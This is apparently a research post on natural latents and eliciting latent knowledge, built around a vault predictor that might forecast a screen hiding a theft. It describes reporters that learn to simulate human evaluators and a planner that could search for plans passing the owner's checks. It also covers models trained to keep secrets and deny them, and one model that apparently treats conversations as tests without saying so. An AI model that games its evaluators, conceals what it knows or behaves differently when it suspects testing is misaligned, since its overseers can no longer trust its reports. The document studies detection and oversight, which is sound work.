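J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

where h(t) is the list of activations at position t in the text, h_final(t′) is the final layer's list at the same or a later position, and the average covers 1,000 prompts. J estimates how a small change at one point affects the final layer from then on. Combining J with the step that turns the final layer into words gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many contexts finds directions that tend to lead to a word in general, even when the model isn't about to produce it.

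About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. To compare them with the rest, the researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" and a concept, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The word directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the resulting pattern.

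That small part had most of the effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then replaced the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. When they swapped only the part in the word directions, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest at the same strength.

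The model also uses these directions in other computations. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 such swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, the appropriate new answer ranked first in 76. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

This is encouraging for legibility because researchers don't have to guess the names of some of the variables a model reasons with. But the experiments also showed that forecasts can bypass these variables. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced its "Spanish" word direction with the "French" one, it answered that the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines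 of text at about the right length, although numbers appeared in its word directions only when someone asked about the length.

Of these tasks, continuing a passage is the most like forecasting a video. So an owner who found the word "flaw" in the predictor's activations would need to check that the forecast depends on it. Asking the model about the diamond might bring more information into the word directions, but then the owner would be relying on the model's answer, as they would with ARC's reporter.

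The method also finds only concepts with single-token names, so it can't return a latent that people have no word for. Gurnee and colleagues measured what the model could report, not whether a person given the word could predict when its direction will be active. The vault's predictor produces video, so it has no word directions, though Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model able to generate images might develop a visual equivalent.

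### Human records, human goals and human senses

Every result so far about models agreeing with one another is open to the objection that the models all learned from records made by humans. People chose what to photograph, built cameras for the kind of light they can see, and wrote the captions. Networks trained on those records should resemble one another even if the world favours no particular set of concepts. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures broadens the data, but people also designed the instruments and decided where to point them. *Convergence Without Understanding* also attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data.

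None of the evidence above answers this objection to the claim that all capable minds converge. The objection is weaker against the hope that people will understand current models, because a network that learned from human records is more likely to have human concepts. But a predictor like the vault's learns from fixed cameras and actuator settings, without a photographer or captions, so the results for language and image models may not carry over to it. A useful experiment would be to train networks on sensor recordings that nobody had selected and test whether people still recognise the latents.

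A related objection is that concepts depend on what an agent wants and can sense. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes that different systems will converge, and acknowledges that it covers much of the same ground as an earlier post, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Senses matter because they determine the observables. A predictor with an infrared camera could have a latent for which parts of the wall someone had recently touched, and the owner would have no matching expectations.

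Goals affect which distinctions people bother to name, but not which latents are natural in a distribution. A jeweller needs several grades of flaw where most people need only "flawed" and "not flawed", but could explain the grades to anyone who can see the flaws. "Stolen" is harder to recover from the footage, because whether someone has stolen the diamond or merely moved it depends on who owns it.

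Some human concepts also fail the conditions altogether. One example is whether the lock with two dials is open. A reader of the 2023 review *Natural Abstractions* gave another, the number three, because a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor each give no information about "three".

The hardest objection concerns predictors that are much better than people. Such a predictor assigns different probabilities than people do, so the theorem no longer guarantees that people's hidden variables determine its latents. It might use a tiny vibration in the picture to infer that someone has opened a door three floors below. People could learn that concept once someone explained it. But the predictor might also use a combination of hundreds of such signals that has no short explanation. The review lists separately the claim that general minds can learn one another's abstractions, and allows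 an exception for larger systems that track more detail than people can, which are the systems people would most need to understand.

### What the later theorems added

Wentworth described the core theory as about 80% settled. *Natural Abstractions*, by Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner, later disputed this and listed claims that the theorems did not support. Work on natural latents has since closed some of these gaps.

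| Missing in 2023 | Position now |
|---|---|
| Results for finite systems | Largely closed by theorems with explicit error bounds |
| Full proofs | Closed for the main theorems on natural latents, after one proof failed and another replaced it |
| A way to divide the whole summary into separate concepts | Partly closed by condensation, which separates latents by scope |
| Independence from the choice of variables | Open, since the translation theorem assumes a shared division |
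| A proof that the summaries are small | Open |
| A proof that training leads different minds to the same concepts | Open |
| An account of how minds encode abstractions | Open |
| Major experiments | Mostly open |

The progress on finite systems matters most for ordinary objects. The review gives the example of a turning gear, whose speed matters to someone a few feet away. In another galaxy, noise would have destroyed all information about that speed. The telephone theorem describes what survives at infinite distance, where the gear's speed is as irrelevant as the position of one molecule. Natural latents can describe what two nearby pieces of the gear share.

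How large the latents are is still an open question because the conditions do not limit their size. Wentworth once called it "basically proven" that low-dimensional summaries exist for most physical systems. The reviewers replied that the proofs did not address dimension, and Wentworth agreed that he had overstated the result. The sensor pattern is an everyday case where the amount of shared information is very large.

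The most important gap for legibility is that the translation theorem would hold even if the predictor's variables were encrypted versions of the owner's concepts. The owner therefore has to find out by experiment whether people can understand a latent.

### Asking people to predict

Almost anyone can think of a name for a set of examples, so the experiment should test whether the name helps people predict. One version, for a latent with two values, has four steps:

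1. Fix the rule for calculating the latent and draw fresh videos from the predictor. Show one group of people 20 videos, ten with each value, and ask them to agree on a written description.
2. Give the description, without the examples, to a second group. Ask them to predict the latent's value on 200 new videos, half with each value.
3. Ask the second group about 40 interventions. Some change the plan, and people predict what happens to the latent. Others change the latent inside the network, and people predict what happens to the forecast.
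4. Repeat the test with random directions in the activations, signals from an untrained network, and a familiar variable such as whether the lamp is on.

The second group matters because people who study examples can learn to recognize a category without being able to explain it. If people who have only the description can predict the latent, the description must convey what the latent is.

The interventions are meant to catch a wrong description that fits ordinary videos. Suppose the latent records a speck on the camera lens that happens to lie in front of the diamond, and the first group describes it as a flaw in the diamond. The two descriptions predict different things only when a plan turns the camera, because a flaw would move with the diamond and a speck would stay in the same part of the picture. If 5% of the videos involve a turned camera, and half of those have a speck, the wrong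 description would score 97.5% on new videos but zero on videos with both a speck and a turned camera. The interventions should therefore consist of cases where the description and its most plausible alternatives predict different things.

A reasonable standard for understanding is 190 correct answers out of 200 on the new videos and 36 out of 40 on the interventions. If a latent has two equally common values and people make errors equally often on each, 95% accuracy leaves 0.29 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it. An accuracy of 90% would leave 0.47 bits, as much as a single frame leaves about whether the diamond has a flaw. Someone guessing between two answers would get at least 36 of the 40 interventions right less than once in ten million attempts. For a latent with more than two values, the equivalent standard on new videos is for people's answers to remove about 70% of its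 entropy.

These thresholds are judgement calls, and the comparisons in the last step help to interpret them. If people score only 93% when asked whether the lamp is on, the videos may be unclear and the standard too strict. If people do as well with random directions as with the latents, the description probably refers to something so obvious in the videos that almost any signal would track it.

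People who pass on new videos but fail on interventions have learned what the videos look like when the latent is high, so the owner shouldn't rely on their description for an unusual plan. If they fail both tests, the latent may combine several things that are easy to understand separately, as "exactly one mark is present" combines the flaw and the stain, so it is worth dividing the information differently and testing again. If no division helps, the owner can still use software to warn when the latent's value changes, but nobody will be able to explain what the warning means.

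## Working through the vault: does the predictor expect a screen?

The predicted video for a plan ends with a diamond on the pedestal. The owner wants to know whether this is the original diamond or a picture of one on a screen. To find out from the predictor's distribution, the owner first has to decide which of at least three latents "the diamond" refers to.

| Latent | Pieces of video that share it | What it settles |
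|---|---|---|
| Shape and optical properties | Frames at different times | Whether two frames show the same stone |
| Position and orientation at one time | Patches within one frame | Where the stone is in that frame |
| Law of motion | Groups of three successive frames | Where the stone will be next |

People rely on all three when they say that the diamond is still in the vault. They mean that something with that appearance has moved, in a way the law allows, from where it was to somewhere inside the walls. After a screen goes up, the late frames still show an appearance and a position, but both are those of the picture on the screen.

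### The flaw test

Wentworth's test for a screen relies on small flaws. Suppose the predictor assigns some probability to a flaw appearing in the early frames. If seeing that flaw would give no information about the late frames, a different object is producing the late image.

Suppose the diamond has a flaw with probability 1/2, and the owner compares a block of early frames with a block of late ones. Without a screen, the two blocks agree about the flaw 99% of the time. With a screen that shows another diamond, which also has a flaw with probability 1/2, they agree only half the time.

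| Early frames | Late frames | Plan without a screen | Plan with a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Flaw | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| Flaw | No flaw | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| No flaw | Flaw | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| No flaw | No flaw | 0.495 | 0.25 |

The blocks share 1 + 0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.919 bits without a screen and none with one. The late frames show a flaw half the time under either plan, so looking at them alone would not help tell the plans apart.

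Suppose the owner runs the test by sampling 20 forecasts and rejects the plan if the early and late frames disagree in three or more. This rule wrongly rejects about one in 1,000 plans without a screen and wrongly passes about one in 5,000 plans with a screen. Those error rates would be low enough for a single plan, but the planner searches through many. Among a million plans with a screen, about 200 would pass by luck, so the owner should use fresh samples to retest any plan that passes.

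The predictor may also assign a screen some probability s between 0 and 1. The blocks then agree with probability 0.99 − 0.49s, so an agreement of 94.1% implies s = 0.1, as long as nothing else could have weakened the link. As s rises, the shared information falls faster than the agreement does, from 0.677 bits at s = 0.1 to 0.181 bits at s = 0.5.

The predictor's input includes the video so far. If that video already shows the diamond clearly, the flaw is no longer in doubt, so it can't share information with anything. The owner can instead give the predictor two versions of the past video, one with a flaw and one edited to remove it. The predicted chance of a flaw in the late frames should then drop from 0.99 to 0.01 if the plan has no screen, and stay the same if it has one. The edit has to be good enough that the predictor doesn't treat the video as strange in some other way.

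### Telling a screen from darkness

Blur or darkness would also break the link between early and late frames. As a control, the owner needs to check whether two blocks of late frames still share a flaw with each other.

| What happens under the plan | Early and late blocks share | Two late blocks share |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view | 0.919 bits | 0.919 bits |
| A screen shows another diamond | 0 | 0.919 bits |
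| The lamp fails, or the lens blurs | 0 | 0 |

Only the screen leaves the late frames consistent with one another but unrelated to the early ones. In the terms of condensation, one latent covering all the blocks has become two latents, each covering a separate set of blocks.

The control misses one kind of screen. If the picture always shows the same perfect diamond, the late frames don't vary, so they share no information about flaws and the result looks the same as it would in darkness. But the owner can tell the two apart, because the predictor, given a past video of a flawed diamond, will forecast a sharp image of a flawless one.

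Wentworth also considered detecting the second diamond by counting the possible values of the whole summary. One flaw gives two values, and two independent flaws give four. He noted that other changes could easily spoil the count. For example, a lamp that may or may not fail halfway through also doubles it.

### A screen that reproduces every flaw

Wentworth claims only that the test works if the picture is an imperfect simulation of the real diamond. A thief whose picture copied every flaw in the diamond would pass the test.

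The owner can still detect a nearly perfect copy by testing flaws one at a time. Suppose there are 20 possible flaws, each independently present with probability 1/2, and the picture reproduces 19 of them. The total shared information falls from 18.4 bits to 17.5, which is easy to overlook, but the shared information for the missing flaw falls from 0.919 bits to zero.

A recording is harder to detect. If the screen replays footage of the real diamond, the late frames still show every flaw, but the information about the flaws reaches them through the recording instead of through the stone. The owner can still try variations of the plan on the predictor without carrying them out. If the lamp swings to the left at a random moment after the recording was made, the glint on a real diamond should move with it, but the glint in the recording won't. A screen that calculated the right reflections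 would also pass this test, so the owner would need another.

If a screen plan and an honest plan give the same forecasts however the owner varies what comes next, every latent computed from those forecasts is also the same, so no analysis of the distribution can separate the two plans. Examining the network's internals might separate them, because the network could calculate the same forecasts differently for each plan, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

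I think this objection is weaker than it first appears for screens that thieves would build, because thieves have to copy details without knowing which ones the owner will check. I think it is stronger for plans that a planner finds, since the planner will search for whatever passes the flaw test if passing improves its score.

### What happens behind the screen

ARC argues that the predictor must take account of tampering. This applies to the screen, because the late frames depend on the screen, but not to the diamond behind it, whose location an efficient predictor may never calculate. The predictor could therefore give a high probability to a screen without having an internal variable for the diamond's location.

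Wentworth's proposal to run the law of motion forward works well if the diamond was already moving. Suppose a trolley is carrying the diamond away, and in the last three frames it was 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 metres from the pedestal. At constant speed, each position is twice the previous one minus the one before that, so the diamond reaches a door at 5 metres after 13 more frames. If the owner can read each position to within about a millimetre, the predicted position after those 13 frames is off by only about two centimetres.

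The calculation is much less useful if the diamond is sitting still when the screen goes up. The law of motion implies that an object will stay where it is if nobody touches it, but the owner is worried that somebody will. Simulating the scene then requires latents for how thieves behave and some evidence about whether one is in the room. Nobody has yet extracted laws like these from a trained video predictor in a form that could simulate a whole scene.

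If the vault can take the screen down again, the owner may have a simpler option, which is to ask for the forecast of a longer plan that ends by removing it. The predictor then has to forecast what the camera will see on the pedestal, so the diamond's location affects the video again. This fails if the plan has made the screen impossible to remove. It also relies on forecasts for an unusual plan, the kind the predictor has had the least training on.

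### A faithful copy

A thief could also replace the diamond with a physical fake. If the fake has its own flaws, the flaw test exposes it and gives the same result as for a screen, because the late frames agree with one another but not with the early ones. Taking down a screen would not expose the fake.

The shape and optical properties of a copy with the same flaws, however, are the same latent as the original's, since nobody could tell from any frame which stone it shows. The two stones differ in their history. If the swap happens in view, it can be seen from the stones' positions, because one stone travels to the door and another arrives. If it happens behind a screen, nothing the vault's camera records depends on which stone is which.

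More observations can help. A corridor camera might show a stone with the same flaw leaving the building. The flaw would link the early vault frames to the corridor frames, but it would also link both to the late vault frames. The owner would learn that there are two matching stones, but not which one is the original. ARC's objection to relying on ever more sensors also applies here. If the owner wants that particular diamond, the footage may not show whether it is still in the vault.

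### Picking out the diamond's information

All of this assumes the owner can separate information about the diamond from everything else in the footage. Comparing everything the early and late frames share would not work, because a screen leaves much of it intact. The camera's fixed sensor pattern, for example, appears in every frame whether the lens is pointing at a diamond or a picture.

The flaw test needs less separation than a full reading of the predictor would. The owner needs a rule for identifying the flaw in the early frames, when the diamond is plainly visible and people can check the rule's answers. The owner can then measure how much the late frames reveal about that one variable, without dividing those frames into objects. The control does require finding a flaw in the late frames, but only as it appears in the image, so people can check this too.

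Noticing a change that the owner didn't think to test for is harder, because it would require dividing the whole summary into separate, recognisable parts. The methods for dividing latents can't yet do this for a real scene.

### Training a reporter instead

The alternative is to train the predictor's second output, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains precisely why this can produce a reporter that imitates human belief.

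They represent the environment as a network of causes and effects that also includes the system's answers and its training reward. An answer is honest if it gives the most probable value under the system's own model, given what the system observes. The reward can depend only on what the evaluator observes, so it reflects the evaluator's best guess about the diamond. A system that always answers with that guess is an "evaluation simulator".

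One theorem shows that if evaluators make mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the best possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. For example, if glare makes people label an empty pedestal "diamond present", the best-scoring answer is "diamond present".

The other theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training method that selects systems only by their performance may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

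This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The second theorem shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, but the training might still produce an honest system. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the network's internals as well, which could select one system over the other. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Natural latents are meant to address whether such shared variables exist.

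Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers favouring the direct translator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The translator's answers should vary more than the human simulator's, because only the translator's answer changes when there is a screen. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person watching the video would give a screen a 5% chance, this reporter says "screen" 5% of the time, whether or not there is one, so its answers are no more informative than the human simulator's.

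Searching for latents avoids the problem with the reward because it uses no human labels, but the owner can still choose the wrong variable. Suppose that under some plan, the late frames show a diamond in 90% of forecasts and an empty pedestal in the rest. Any late frame reveals which, so "the video appears to show a diamond" is redundant across the late frames, and a search there will easily find it. This is the variable that the human simulator reports. Whether the real diamond is in the vault is not redundant across those frames once a screen might be up. An owner who searched only the late frames and labelled the result "diamond" would repeat the reporter's mistake. The flaw test avoids this by comparing frames from before and after the possible tampering.

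### Experiments on undisclosed knowledge

Researchers have recently tested several ways to recover information that affects a language model's outputs but the model doesn't state. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by prompting the model and by examining its internals.

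In a later, larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model: one with a secret word, one that followed an encoded instruction, and one that answered as if the user were a particular gender. All three denied having the information when asked. A smaller model, acting as auditor, had to guess the secret.

The most effective method was to write the start of a reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. The auditor then succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, but much less often for the word. Reading the model's internals also helped, but less. The same readings taken before the secret training gave little or no help, so the signal came from that training. In an earlier draft, the internal methods looked unrealistically good on the secret word because the narrow training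 data left obvious traces in the activations. Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data removed this advantage.

Secrets planted by researchers may be easier to find than information that a model conceals for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. Across ten answers per question, one model's answers originally included 26% of the facts. Further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects raised this to 73%. No method removed every falsehood, and the researchers found no evidence that sparse autoencoders helped.

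This is encouraging for trained reporters, since honesty on some subjects carried over to others. But people already know these facts, so a model that answered with whatever a well-informed person believes would score as well as one that reported its own information. The test therefore can't distinguish the two reporters that ARC worried about.

The current tool most like ARC's reporter is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, then applied them to the secret-keeping models. The oracles identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. For the secret word, the figures were 21% and 4%.

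Two other papers give reasons for caution. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions of activations often reflect what the describing model already knows, and that methods could succeed on popular benchmarks without any access to the target model's internals. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave an oracle unable to detect the concepts it should reveal. In the vault, such an oracle could describe everything in the room except the screen.

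A method from Anthropic is closer in spirit to natural latents because its main training uses no labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the activations' variance. Both models first learned from another language model's summaries of text, which helped keep the descriptions readable.

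Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these descriptions to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test without saying so. They checked 50 positions in each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. This included 4% of responses in ordinary coding conversations and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate generally fell when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, as it should if the descriptions track something real. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had read, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than specific details.

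None of these experiments used natural latents. They didn't test whether a recovered signal was redundant across separate observations or explained the dependence between them. They also used language models, which can put a secret into words, whereas the vault's predictor produces only video. In a more direct experiment, researchers would train a video predictor on a simulated vault where they know which plans lead to a screen. They could then measure how often the flaw test finds the screens, including screens that replay a recording, and how often a reporter trained only on the easy cases does.
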